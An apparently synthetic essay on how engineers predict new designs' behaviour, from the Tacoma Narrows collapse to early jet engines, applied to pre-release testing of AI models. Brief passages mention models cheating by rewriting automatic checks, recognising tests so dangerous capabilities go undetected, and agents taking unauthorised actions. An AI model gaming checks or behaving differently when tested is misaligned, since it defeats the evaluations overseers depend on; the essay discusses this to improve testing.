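# How Engineers Predict the Behaviour of New Technologies, and What This Means for Testing AI Systems Before Release

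## What engineers know about a design before it is used

Engineers have to predict how a new machine will behave before anyone has used it. They draw on theory, scale models, tests and the record of earlier machines, and some of their predictions have been far more accurate than others.

In the 1840s Robert Stephenson and his colleagues planned to carry a railway across the Menai Strait in Wales through two hollow iron beams with spans of 450 feet. Nobody had built a bridge of this kind. Their tests showed that the thin plates along the top would buckle under compression, as the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti recounts in Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*. They designed the beams to resist buckling, and the Britannia Bridge carried trains from 1850 until a fire in 1970.

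The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself within a minute of launch on its first flight in 1996. It used navigation software that had worked for years on its predecessor, Ariane 4, and according to Dreamsongs' *Lessons From The Science of Nothing At All*, the code was unchanged.

Stephenson's group tested their beam because they knew it was new. The Ariane engineers had a part with an excellent record, but the record came from a different rocket. A prediction is therefore easier to judge if we know how much of the design the engineers had really seen before.

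### Normal and radical design

The usual vocabulary for this comes from Vincenti's 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He took the words "normal" and "radical" from Edward Constant, a historian of the turbojet, who had adapted Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal and extraordinary science. He took the idea of an operational principle, or working principle, from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A device's operational principle is the explanation of how its parts act together to achieve its purpose.

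The software engineer Michael Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, explains the idea with a pendulum clock. A falling weight drives a train of gears, and a toothed wheel lets the train advance by one tooth at each swing of the pendulum. Since each swing takes almost the same time, the position of the hands shows how much time has passed. An engineer also needs to know how to arrange the parts. Schmidt (2008), in *What Structural Engineers Know*, describes the normal configuration as the arrangement engineers commonly agree best embodies the principle. The principle and the configuration together form the first of Vincenti's six categories of engineering knowledge.

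In normal design the engineer knows both and has good reason to expect that they will work. Vincenti's example is the aircraft engine before the turbojet. Designers took for granted that it would be a four-stroke petrol engine with pistons, and that its cylinders would be arranged in a circle if it was air-cooled and in straight banks if it was liquid-cooled. They worked on reducing weight and fuel consumption or increasing power, which could be very hard.

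Vincenti calls a design radical when the right arrangement of its parts, and perhaps its working principle too, is "largely unknown". Engineers working on such a design cannot presume that they will succeed, and they hope for something that works well enough to justify more development. The turbojet of the 1930s was a radical design. It burned fuel continuously in a stream of air and had no pistons, so long experience with piston engines gave its designers little guidance on whether a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine would run together in flight.

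Most designs fall somewhere between normal and radical. Jackson points out that no design is radical in every respect, and gives Karl Benz's 1886 car as an example. Benz had already built petrol engines, and the car ran. Its worst fault was the steering, which relied on a single front wheel, probably because Benz could not work out how to turn two wheels at the different angles a curve requires. A carriage builder had patented a solution some seventy years earlier, but Benz had not heard of it. According to Jackson, car design became normal design only in the 1920s.

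Engineers can spend years finding out what to measure. By about 1918 pilots were asking for aircraft that were stable, responsive and unsurprising to fly, but nobody knew which measurable properties of an aeroplane would produce those qualities. Designers, pilots and instrument engineers worked on the question for about a quarter of a century. They found good answers for the standard aeroplane of the day, which had a single straight wing and a tail at the rear. A designer who changed that arrangement could not assume that the same answers applied.

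### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Gaps in engineers' knowledge of how a machine will behave can be classed, from least to most severe, as risk, uncertainty or ignorance. Under *risk*, the engineer can list the possible outcomes and has good grounds for giving each a probability. A manufacturer with service records from thousands of piston engines can state the chance that one will stop in the next hundred hours. Under *uncertainty*, the engineer can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for the probabilities. The designer of the first turbojet could foresee that a turbine blade might crack, but had no records to show how often. The economist Frank Knight made this distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. Under *ignorance*, the list itself is incomplete, and the failure that occurs is not on it.

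Vincenti comes close to describing ignorance when he says that engineers searching for brand-new knowledge have to try things because "you can't foresee the outcome". His example, the Britannia Bridge, also shows that engineers can overcome ignorance. The buckling of thin iron plates was a new phenomenon, and nobody could have assigned it a sensible probability beforehand. Once a test beam had buckled, the engineers knew what to look for and could study it.

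Ignorance is a problem for forecasters because a forecast in effect assigns a probability of zero to any outcome missing from its list, and nothing in the arithmetic reveals the omission. A calculated failure rate of one in a million covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Normal design reduces this problem but does not remove it, because earlier machines of a similar design have already failed in most of the ways they can, and engineers have added those failures to the list. Ariane 5's navigation software seemed to be a product of normal design, which is why its failure is instructive.

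### Four kinds of surprise

When a machine behaves in a way its designers did not predict, the remedy depends on what kind of mistake they made. The simplest is a wrong estimate of a known quantity. Every aircraft designer includes weight in the calculations, yet the textbook chapter *Principles of Flight Vehicle Design* lists weight growth among the common ways in which designs fail. Such errors are to be expected, because designers make their first choices while the shape of the aircraft is incomplete and the predicted loads are only approximate. Engineers can leave a margin for these errors because they know which number might be wrong.

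Sometimes the theory omits a phenomenon altogether. Early pendulum clocks, Jackson relates, ran faster in winter and slower in summer. The time of one small swing, there and back, is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the pendulum and g the strength of gravity. The formula is sound, but anyone who treats L as fixed has left out the fact that metal expands as it warms. Steel lengthens by about 12 parts in a million for each degree Celsius. Because T depends on the square root of L, the swing slows by half that proportion, or about half a second a day per degree. Between a room at 5 degrees and the same room at 25, the clock's rate changes by about ten seconds a day. A more careful measurement of the rod in January would not have helped. Clockmakers needed to know about expansion, and their remedy was a pendulum that compensates for temperature.

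A third kind of surprise comes from interactions between parts that engineers understood separately. Telephone companies had this problem late in the twentieth century when they added features such as call forwarding and call barring. If a parent bars calls from the house to a certain number, and a child rings a friend whose telephone forwards to that number, the call may go through even though each feature works as its designer intended. Jackson writes that such interactions hugely increased the cost and difficulty of building telephone software, and that complex systems of every kind have the same problem. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations, since twenty features make 190 pairs even before counting groups of three. *Principles of Flight Vehicle Design* describes excessive optimism about fitting subsystems together as a common failure in aerospace.

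The remaining kind is a test that did not resemble use. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, so years of successful flights on the older rocket had never exposed the software to the conditions it met on the new one. *Problems, Solutions and Requirements* (Jackson, 2008) lists the lessons that followed, which were to include data on the rocket's trajectory in the test requirements and to run complete closed-loop tests, in which the software steers a simulated rocket and receives the results as sensor readings.

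One could also class the Ariane failure as an interaction between old software and a new rocket, since the boundaries between these kinds of failure are not sharp. The label matters less than what would have exposed the error before launch. For Ariane 5, a realistic simulation of the flight would probably have done so, however the failure is classed.

### How an AI model is made and released

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In the first stage, called pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the model makes a mistake,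 such as predicting the next word badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The second stage, post-training, often includes reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, the training process rewards desirable ones and penalises undesirable ones, and the weights shift towards whatever earned a reward. The reward may reflect people's preferences between answers or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

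They then combine the model with other software to make a usable system. A filter may block harmful requests, and other programs may let the model search the web, make plans and carry out tasks on a computer. Deployment means making this system available for its intended use. A pre-deployment evaluation tests the model's capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it to users. Companies can also deploy models internally, so the developer's own staff may already be using the model when this evaluation takes place.

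Such evaluations can measure a model's *capability*, which is what it can do, or its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. For example, a coding model that has to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic checks may be capable of cheating by rewriting the checks. Its propensity to cheat is how often it does this when simply asked for a repair. One successful demonstration establishes a capability, but a failed attempt does not rule it out, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Propensity can change with the situation, so the accuracy of an estimate depends on which situations the test includes.

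Developers have to measure these things because they did not design the behaviour piece by piece, as the maker of an aeroplane does. In *What Engineers Know*, Pitt (2001) sets out Vincenti's account of normal design, in which engineers work down through five levels. They define the project, lay out the whole aeroplane, divide it into major components such as the wing, divide the wing's design into disciplines such as aerodynamics and structure, and arrive at narrow problems such as the shape of the wing's cross-section. They can work on each narrow problem in semi-isolation and then check how the solution affects the rest of the design. By the end, somebody has chosen every part for a reason and has an idea of what it will do.

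Developers choose the structure of an AI model's network, the data and the rewards, but the training algorithm sets the weights. The model learns from data instead of hand-written instructions, as Bengio and colleagues explain, and forms its own internal representations of patterns. An engineer who wants to know how the model will answer a request for a dangerous recipe has no drawing to consult and has to run the model. Polanyi argued that nobody could tell from a complete physical and chemical description of an object whether it was a machine, or how it worked. An engineer with a full printout of a model's weights is in a similar position.

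Much therefore depends on the tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Stephenson did not face this problem, because an iron beam bends under a test load just as it does under a train.

### Reading historical cases

Much of the evidence on how well engineers predict comes from history, and historians already know how the technology turned out. In *The Technical Shaping of Technology*, a study of Thomas Edison's electric lighting, Vincenti (1995) acknowledges that he writes as an engineer "who knows the technical outcome" and can therefore see why it was necessary. He adds that Edison and his associates could not have known the argument for why it was necessary when they began, and had to learn it as they went along. The argument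 looks compelling partly because Vincenti presents it apart from the circumstances in which Edison had to find it.

People make the same error when they look back at accidents. Before the launch of Ariane 5, the missing trajectory data was one of a great many things that somebody might have checked. It looks like an obvious omission now because we know how the rocket failed. It is fairer to judge such a case by what the engineers had measured or written down beforehand, and by what else was worrying them at the time.

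Collections of failures also mislead, because they leave out the predictions that held. Nobody holds an inquiry into a bridge that stands as its designer calculated. Jackson names the space shuttle Challenger, the Tacoma Narrows bridge and the Comet airliner as the most notorious engineering failures, and notes that people see them, rightly or wrongly, as blemishes on a long record of improving success. Suppose a study of twenty collapsed bridges finds that fifteen had spans beyond their designers' experience. To judge how dangerous it is to build such spans, we also need to know how many bridges with them stayed up. Fifteen collapses would be 5% of all such bridges if 300 had been built, but 0.5% if 3,000 had.

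It means little that the designers of a failed machine lacked complete knowledge, because the designers of successful machines lacked it too. Vincenti, in a passage that Pitt quotes, treats decisions based on incomplete or uncertain knowledge as an ordinary part of design.

Engineers can predict a design's behaviour accurately even when the design is flawed. Tests for the Britannia Bridge found the main structural problem, but Vincenti calls the bridge "in a sense a failure" as a design, because it used more material than it should have and had poor ventilation, and engineers built only a few others of the type. The industry the cases come from also matters. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, by Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, points out that Vincenti took his examples from mid-twentieth-century aircraft design, and that he acknowledged the bias. His engineers could learn from wind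 tunnels, test pilots and many similar earlier aeroplanes, which is more than the makers of most new technologies can count on.

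## Judging how new a design is

Before engineers can apply old knowledge to a new design, they must find out how much of it still holds. They can use Vincenti's six categories of design knowledge for this, because labelling the whole design normal or radical is too coarse. Vincenti drew up the categories to describe what engineers know, and Stacey and colleagues list what each one contains. An engineer can turn each category into a question about a new design.

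| Category | What it contains | Question about the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | The working principle and the usual arrangement of parts | Has either changed? |
| Criteria and specifications | The qualities a design must have, and the values that are good enough | Do they cover everything that could now go wrong? |
| Theoretical tools | Mathematics, physical theory and simplifying assumptions | Are the simplifications still safe? |
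| Quantitative data | Measurements, and recommended values based on them | Does the design lie within the range engineers have measured? |
| Practical considerations | Lessons from manufacture, use and maintenance, including rules of thumb | Will people build and use it as they did the earlier ones? |
| Design instrumentalities | Procedures, ways of thinking and skilled judgement | Did the designers gain their judgement on similar designs? |

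A single change to a familiar design can cause trouble. The Liberty ships of the Second World War were ordinary cargo ships, except that their builders welded the steel plates together instead of riveting them. Some broke up in conditions that would not have threatened riveted ships, according to the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006).

Stacey and colleagues argue that the list needs a seventh category for methods, which they define as explicit procedures that one engineer can teach another. One example is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how a design could fail, how likely and serious each failure would be, and how to detect it. Test procedures are also methods. A procedure that suited the old design may not suit the new one, even if engineers carry it out perfectly.

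### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State fell in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a steady wind of about 42 miles an hour. David Blockley, a structural engineer at the University of Bristol, describes the case in *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* (1980). The deck had moved in the wind ever since builders laid it. On the last day, a connection that damped twisting slipped at mid-span, where it joined the deck to the cables. The deck then twisted harder and harder until the hangers broke. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the bridge could safely resist all static forces. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leader of his profession.

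The Tacoma bridge had a span of 2,800 feet, and the two girders along its deck were 39 feet apart, so its span was about 72 times its width. Brady writes in *The 30 year failure cycle* that this was more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had opened in 1931. The comparison of span with depth is less clear. The Tacoma girders were 8 feet deep, giving a span-to-depth ratio of 350. Blockley says the bridge was far more flexible than earlier long spans on both ratios, but Brady puts its span-to-depth ratio close to that of the George Washington Bridge.

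The two accounts are compatible if the George Washington Bridge was an exception, which it probably was. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* recounts that the bridge's designer, O. H. Ammann, left out the stiffening trusses that earlier engineers thought necessary to keep a deck from undulating. But his deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, while Moisseiff's weighed less than 6,000. Anyone who compared only the decks' depth would have found a successful precedent and overlooked how much wider and heavier it was.

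The bridge looked fairly ordinary on the first line of the checklist. Cables held up a deck, as they had for more than a century. Moisseiff's main change to the arrangement was to use solid plate girders instead of the usual open truss, which saved material. Wind that hits a flat face breaks up into eddies, which can push a deck up and down in a regular rhythm. Blockley attributes the oscillations to this effect. Engineers now usually explain the final twisting as flutter, in which the deck's own movement draws energy from the wind.

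The theoretical tools were sound within their limits. Melan's theory, from the end of the nineteenth century, had let engineers design much lighter decks that would still carry their loads. The worst gap was in the design criteria. Designers checked that a suspension bridge could withstand steady wind pressure, but they had no requirement for how it should move in the wind, so nobody had to calculate its motion.

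But engineers had met the problem before. Wind had destroyed suspension bridges as early as 1818, and the Menai bridge vibrated when it opened in 1826. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied the failures and used stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to hold the deck still. They worked so well that later designers came to consider the stays redundant, as Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, explains in American Scientist (2004). By the end of the 1930s, several slender bridges were moving unexpectedly. Engineers added cables but could not agree where to put them, because they did not fully understand the motion.

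Sir Alfred Pugsley, a British structural engineer, concluded that bridge designers had become too inward-looking and had missed what other fields knew about aerodynamics. The historian David Billington found published accounts of nineteenth-century failures that closely resembled the film of the Tacoma collapse, and argued that Ammann's decision had led directly to the collapse. Several prominent bridge engineers attacked his paper, and one of them, Herbert Rothman, wanted to "remove the undeserved blame" from the designers. Whoever deserves the blame, the designers left wind-driven oscillation off their list of possible outcomes even though accounts of it had already been published.

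A designer who worked through the checklist in 1938 would have found two clear warnings in the bridge's ratio of span to width and its solid girders. These would have justified testing a model in moving air before building the bridge, though the designer could not have predicted the result from them.

### Failures about thirty years apart

Tacoma Narrows is one of a series of bridge failures that some engineers have used to make predictions. In their 1977 paper *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 accidents and picked out a group in which a well-established type of bridge suddenly failed. The Dee Bridge in England failed in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. Two box-girder bridges, at Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne, failed in 1970. The intervals between these dates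 are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years.

Sibly and Walker argued that designers neglect some factor because it has little effect on the early, small examples of a type. The factor becomes more important as the bridges grow. By then the designers have forgotten what their method took for granted, and one of them, in words quoted by American Scientist, "simply extended the design method once too often". At Quebec the compression members were far bigger than those in ordinary bridges. Within a week of the collapse, a reporter for *Engineering News* complained that engineers had applied the same rules to them without experiments to confirm that the rules held. Sibly and Walker suggested that the thirty-year interval might be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next, though Brady notes that they offered the timing only as a point for discussion.

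In the early 1990s, Petroski went further and projected the series forward. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported his prediction that a major cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck, would fail catastrophically in or around 2000. He chose this type because its spans were growing quickly and the cables on several bridges had vibrated unexpectedly, so engineers had to fit dampers. But no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically by 2004, when he returned to the subject.

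He proposed instead that two footbridges had continued the pattern. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000, both because they swayed sideways. A walker pushes to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so the sideways push repeats at half the frequency of the footfalls. Designers had always left this push out of their calculations. On these two bridges, its frequency was close to the structure's natural frequency of sideways movement. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which increased the movement. The Paris bridge had passed a test in which 150 people danced to a beat chosen to reveal such weaknesses.

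The Millennium Bridge fits Sibly and Walker's explanation well, since a neglected force became important in a familiar type of structure. It is weak support for Petroski's prediction, because he had named a different type of bridge and a catastrophic failure. The Millennium Bridge stayed up, and it reopened in 2002 after engineers had cured the swaying. If swaying counts, then the sideways motion of the Auckland Harbour Bridge under a crowd of protesters in 1975 and of the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987 should count too, along with the cable vibrations of the 1990s, and there is then no thirty-year gap.

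The predicted date was also flexible. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later excluded the collapse because it was caused by undersized connecting plates rather than a new kind of behaviour. But a range of seven years either side of the predicted date covers 15 years in every 30, so half of all bridge failures would fall inside it by chance.

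The original series has a similar weakness. Fix the first and last dates, and suppose that the three failures between them fell at random within the 123 years. The chance that all four gaps would be at least 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. This seems impressive for so few cases, but the sum is valid only if there were no other failures to choose from. If twenty failures were prominent enough to compete for the three middle places, there would be 1,140 ways of choosing three. On average, chance alone would then produce about 0.8 series as well spaced as this one.

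The series could have included other failures. The Kings Bridge in Melbourne cracked in 1962 because its high-tensile steel, new to Australia, was brittle. The Point Pleasant Bridge over the Ohio fell in 1967, killing 46 people, after a kind of corrosion cracking that engineers in 1927 did not know could affect such steel in the countryside. Both resemble the other cases in the series more closely than the Tay Bridge, which is included. The Tay Bridge's spans were no longer than those of other bridges of the day, and its designer made a bad estimate of a known load, assuming a wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have met on the night it fell.

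The thirty-year interval is therefore of little use for forecasting, but the explanation is still useful. It suggests that engineers who enlarge a successful design should look up which effects its first designers ignored because they were small, and calculate how large those effects have become. Sibly also described the conditions in which such failures occurred: longer or more slender structures, growing confidence in analysis, or shrinking margins. Engineers can look for these conditions without knowing which bridge will fail next or when.

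### Scoring a project before it is built

Pugsley thought that the people and pressures around a project mattered as much as its dimensions. In his 1973 paper, *The Prediction of Proneness to Structural Accidents*, he drew on past failures to compile a short list of signs that engineers could use to judge a new structure broadly. The signs were new or unusual materials, methods of construction and types of structure; the experience and organisation of the teams; the research behind the design; and the industrial, financial and political climate. Several engineers could assess the same project and compare their answers.

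Pugsley's example of a bad climate was the British airship R101. The Air Minister wanted to fly to India in it in October 1930 and be back in time for a conference in London, and the R101's engineers were competing with those of another airship, the R100, which had just flown to Canada. The R101's engineers cut short their flight tests and modifications, and the airship crashed in France on the way to India. Pugsley also proposed that the chief engineer of any pioneering project have a "sparring partner", a senior colleague with access to almost all the same information and enough standing that the chief could not ignore him.

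In a published comment on the 1973 paper, Blockley accepted that the assessments would be subjective and said that very experienced engineers should make them. He then turned the idea into a scoring system, using 25 statements that ought to be true of a safe project. One is that there is "no step change" in the basic parameters describing the structure's form. Others concern untried materials, the contractor's experience and whether the design contains errors. In *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977), Blockley applied the system to 23 accidents and one existing structure, and his 1980 book gives the details.

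For each accident, he rated his confidence in the statement and how much it had mattered, both on five-point scales from 0.2 to 1, and multiplied the two ratings. Lower confidence got a higher number. A statement in which he had very low confidence and that mattered very much scored 1 × 1 = 1, while one with high confidence and high importance scored 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Each statement's total over the 23 accidents could range from 0.92 to 23.

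Design error scored highest at 15.48, followed by construction error at 11.88 and poor site control by the contractor at 11.76. Inadequate research information scored 10.88. New structural behaviour scored 6.52, a step change in form 5.00 and an unfamiliar type of structure only 3.24. The architect George Atkinson took a similar view of ordinary buildings in *New materials* (1988), arguing that people often wrongly blame innovation when a building fails. A novelty checklist can miss a large share of the danger, because people also make mistakes on familiar designs.

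These scores describe past failures better than they predict new ones. Blockley assigned them himself after reading the inquiry reports, and he warned that the sample was not random because it included only failures important enough to have such reports. The study included almost no successful structures, so we cannot tell whether most safe projects would have scored just as badly. The statements with the highest totals are also the hardest to use for prediction. A designer who knew of an error would correct it, so the statement that there are no errors will nearly always look true beforehand. The statements that an engineer can check before construction, such as whether the form has changed suddenly, had lower totals.

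Oddly, Blockley did not score the statement that no useful information is available in other disciplines. By Pugsley's account, that statement was false at Tacoma Narrows.

Blockley knew that totals to two decimal places suggested more precision than his judgements had, so he tried fuzzy sets, in which a value can belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. In his worked example, a calculation puts the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Doubts about the project widen this to a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 100,000 still fitting best. The width of the range depended on a conversion rule that he assumed for the example and hoped to calibrate against real structures later. In a proper test, engineers would score many projects at the design stage, put the scores away, and check years later whether the projects that failed had scored worse.

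### A new AI model with an old architecture

Suppose a developer's new AI model has the same network structure as its predecessor. The old model worked alone for up to an hour and could edit files. The new one can work for two days, send email and operate other computers, and it can run as 100 copies that exchange messages and split a job between them. The developer has a full set of test results for the old model and wants to rely on as many of them as possible.

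Almost nothing has changed on the first line of the checklist, so many people would call this normal design. Tacoma Narrows, which collapsed, was an ordinary suspension bridge in the same sense. An unchanged network structure is even less reassuring than an unchanged type of bridge, because a model's behaviour depends on its weights, which new training has altered. The developer needs to rerun the old tests before claiming that the new model answers even short questions as safely as the old one did.

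The longer tasks are outside the range of the old data. Suppose the old model took an action its user had not authorised once in every 10,000 steps, and that it took 40 steps an hour. About 0.4% of its one-hour tasks would then include such an action. A two-day task has 1,920 steps, so at the same rate about 17% of them would include one. This calculation assumes that every step carries the same independent risk. That simplification was harmless for short tasks but may not be for long ones. A model that misreads its instructions in the third hour could act on the mistake for the remaining 45 hours, or notice and correct it. The developer can test the assumption by running tasks of two, four and eight hours and checking whether the rate per step stays the same.

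New tools weaken the old results in another way. Tests of a model without email access would have recorded no cases of it emailing a confidential file to a stranger, but that is no evidence of how likely it is to do so once it has an email account. The old criteria may also be unsuitable. A test of whether the model refuses harmful requests in words does not measure what it does with a tool halfway through a harmless request.

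The old results are least useful for predicting how the copies will behave together. A hundred copies make 4,950 pairs, and a test of one copy includes no exchanges between copies. They might catch one another's mistakes or pass them on. There is also far more activity to supervise, since a two-day job by 100 copies produces 4,800 hours of it, while the old model's longest task produced one hour. The developer should ask people who run large computer networks, because they already know a good deal about how faults spread between machines. Pugsley's question about the climate applies too, because a fixed release date would put pressure on the tests that take longest.

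Testing the three changes only one at a time would also be unwise. The George Washington Bridge stood with a shallow deck, but the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose shallow deck was also narrow and light, collapsed. Even if a single copy with email behaves well for two days, and 100 copies without email behave well for an hour, neither result shows how 100 copies with email would behave over two days.

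Some of the old model's test results still apply to the new one. If the old model could do something dangerous, the developer should assume that the new one can too until tests show otherwise. But if the old model failed because it ran out of time, lacked a tool or needed a partner, that failure is no longer a reason to think the new model is safe.

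## Deriving surprising behaviour from theory

Once engineers know what is new in a design, they can sometimes calculate what the change will do before they build anything. Several such calculations predicted problems years before they appeared in any machine. But engineers have ignored some of these predictions, and some calculations have left out the effect that mattered most.

### Propellers near the speed of sound

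Edward Constant called a warning of this kind a *presumptive anomaly*. The existing machine still works, but science implies that it will work badly under future conditions or that a very different machine would do much better. His main example, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), is the replacement of the piston engine and propeller by the turbojet.

A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft while it goes round, so its speed through the air is

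√(V² + (πnD)²)

where V is the aircraft's speed, n the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. Take a propeller 10 feet across that turns 25 times a second. At 250 miles an hour near sea level, its tips move at about 78% of the speed of sound. At 500 miles an hour and 30,000 feet, where sound travels more slowly, they move 8% faster than sound. Shock waves then form on the blades, which lose thrust and gain drag. Slowing the propeller helps only a little, because the aircraft's own speed is already 74% of the speed of sound.

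Aerodynamics also affected the prospects of the alternative, the gas turbine. In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas drives a turbine that turns the compressor. Only the work left over is useful. Suppose a perfect turbine would deliver 100 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 50. If each is 70% efficient, the turbine delivers 70 and the compressor needs 71, so the engine cannot keep itself turning. At 80%, the turbine delivers 80 and the compressor needs 62.5, which leaves 17.5. In the 1920s, the British engineer Alan Griffith developed a theory that treated turbine blades as small wings instead of as the walls of a channel, which gave designers a way to raise efficiency.

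Most experts still thought a jet engine was hopeless. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that at 250 miles an hour it would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine and propeller. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of James Hansen's 1987 history of the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, traces his error to his assumptions, such as that an aircraft turbine would have to be as heavy as an industrial one. The analysis he built on them was sound. His answer also depended on the speed he chose. The share of a jet's power that goes into pushing the aircraft along is

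2 / (1 + W/V)

where W is the speed of the exhaust relative to the aircraft. With an exhaust speed of 2,000 feet per second, the share is 31% at 250 miles an hour and 54% at 500.

Langley was a laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's aeronautical research body. Langley's engineers accepted Buckingham's conclusion for years. In 1928 one of its aerodynamicists, Eastman Jacobs, recommended simple tests of a proposed gas turbine, but the head of the laboratory sided with the engine specialists who had rejected it. Nobody there reworked the problem for 500 miles an hour until 1939. When engineers predict that something will not work, they should record the conditions they assumed, so that others know when to repeat the calculation.

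Frank Whittle considered those conditions as a cadet at the Royal Air Force college at Cranwell, where he wrote a paper arguing that aircraft could reach 500 miles an hour only in the stratosphere and only with a rocket or gas turbine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006), the Air Ministry, advised by Griffith, objected that no available material could stand the heat and stress. Whittle patented his engine in 1930 and first ran it in April 1937, a month after Griffith had reported that jet engines could not compete with conventional ones.

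In Germany, Hans von Ohain, who worked for the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, had an engine running on hydrogen in March 1937, and an aircraft with one of his later engines flew on 27 August 1939. Another German project began in 1936 at the airframe company Junkers, where Herbert Wagner, the head of airframe development, thought the firm's engine division too cautious (*The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Roy Fedden, a leading British piston-engine designer, had predicted in 1933 that the next decade's engines would be "advanced but not radical".

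Historians disagree about how much high-speed aerodynamics influenced the inventors. *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* agrees with Constant that Whittle and von Ohain both saw the need to replace the propeller. In *Engines and Innovation* (1991; put online by NASA, 2023), Virginia Dawson finds little evidence that concerns about propeller tips influenced either man. She thinks both liked the turbojet's simplicity and could see its advantages because neither came from the tradition of adapting car engines. Von Ohain wrote to her in 1987 that he agreed, but his letter explains why the first jet engines succeeded, not why he began working on them.

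Whittle's Cranwell paper is better evidence for Constant, since it starts from the speed of flight. Whittle also had theoretical reasons to expect a gas turbine to work better in the air than on the ground: the air at altitude is cold, and the aircraft's forward speed helps to compress it. This reasoning fits the part of Constant's definition about a better alternative, even if Whittle gave little thought to propeller tips.

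At a conference in Rome in 1935, leading aerodynamicists seriously discussed flight near and above the speed of sound. Engine manufacturers ignored this warning, although von Ohain later said the conference "should have scared the hell out of them" (quoted in Dawson).

### A broken compressor

Jacobs also had an early chance to develop an important part of the jet engine. In 1938 he and Eugene Wasielewski designed an eight-stage axial compressor for a piston engine. It pushed air straight back through alternating rings of moving and fixed blades. Jacobs used the theory of wings to shape the blades, and the first tests showed that the compressor could perform very well. Then it stalled and the blades broke. Jacobs gave up the design after concluding that it had an inherent structural weakness, but Hansen says he was wrong.

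A compressor blade stalls as a wing does, when air meets it at too steep an angle and no longer follows its surface. The flow through the machine can then pulsate and shake the blades until the metal fatigues. Jacobs could have tested whether stall broke the blades by running a rebuilt compressor at the same speed with its outlet open wider, so that it did not stall. The new blades should have survived if stall was the cause, but would have broken again if they were too weak for ordinary running at that speed.

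Wasielewski and others at Langley kept refining the compressor, and their reports on its efficiency seem to have persuaded American companies to choose axial designs for their jet engines. General Electric's own four-stage compressor lost its blades in 1942. Its representative blamed "fatigue caused by pulsating air force", and the company carried on with the design.

A failed test can overturn a theoretical prediction only if engineers know why it failed. Jacobs was right that axial compressors would be troublesome. Whittle and von Ohain both began with the simpler centrifugal type, which flings air outwards from a spinning wheel, and Dawson thinks the American committee on jet propulsion should have backed at least one such design. But the axial compressor eventually prevailed, and German factories were mass-producing an engine with one by 1944.

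### A published warning about fast rolls

In 1948 William Phillips, another Langley engineer, published a NACA technical note called *Effect of Steady Rolling on Longitudinal and Directional Stability*. He predicted that aircraft with short wings and long, heavy fuselages could go out of control if they rolled quickly. Engineers now call the effect inertia coupling.

Most of such an aircraft's mass lies in a line from nose to tail, like a dumbbell. When the aircraft rolls about an axis slightly out of line with the fuselage, its nose and tail tend to swing outwards until the fuselage is broadside to the axis. The tail surfaces resist this as the feathers of an arrow do. Whether they can hold the aircraft straight depends on how fast it rolls compared with how fast it naturally swings back after a disturbance. If nearly all the mass is in the fuselage and damping is ignored, the aircraft diverges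 when

(a² − p²)(b² − p²) < 0

where a is the natural frequency of its up-and-down swing, b that of its side-to-side swing, and p the rate of roll. In other words, the dangerous rates of roll lie between the two frequencies. Suppose an aircraft swings 0.6 times a second up and down and 0.3 times a second from side to side. A roll at 0.2 turns a second, or 72 degrees a second, is safe by this rule, but one at 0.4 turns a second is not.

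On 27 October 1954 the NACA pilot Joseph Walker rolled the experimental Douglas X-3 sharply at 92% of the speed of sound. The X-3 was nearly 67 feet long but had a wingspan of less than 23 feet. Its nose rose by about 20 degrees and swung about 16 degrees sideways. Walker recovered, tried another roll at supersonic speed and lost control again before landing safely. Two weeks earlier, the test pilot George Welch had died when his F-100A fighter broke up. Investigators linked the crash to the same effect. The Air Force grounded the F-100 in November, and the manufacturer enlarged the plane's fin.

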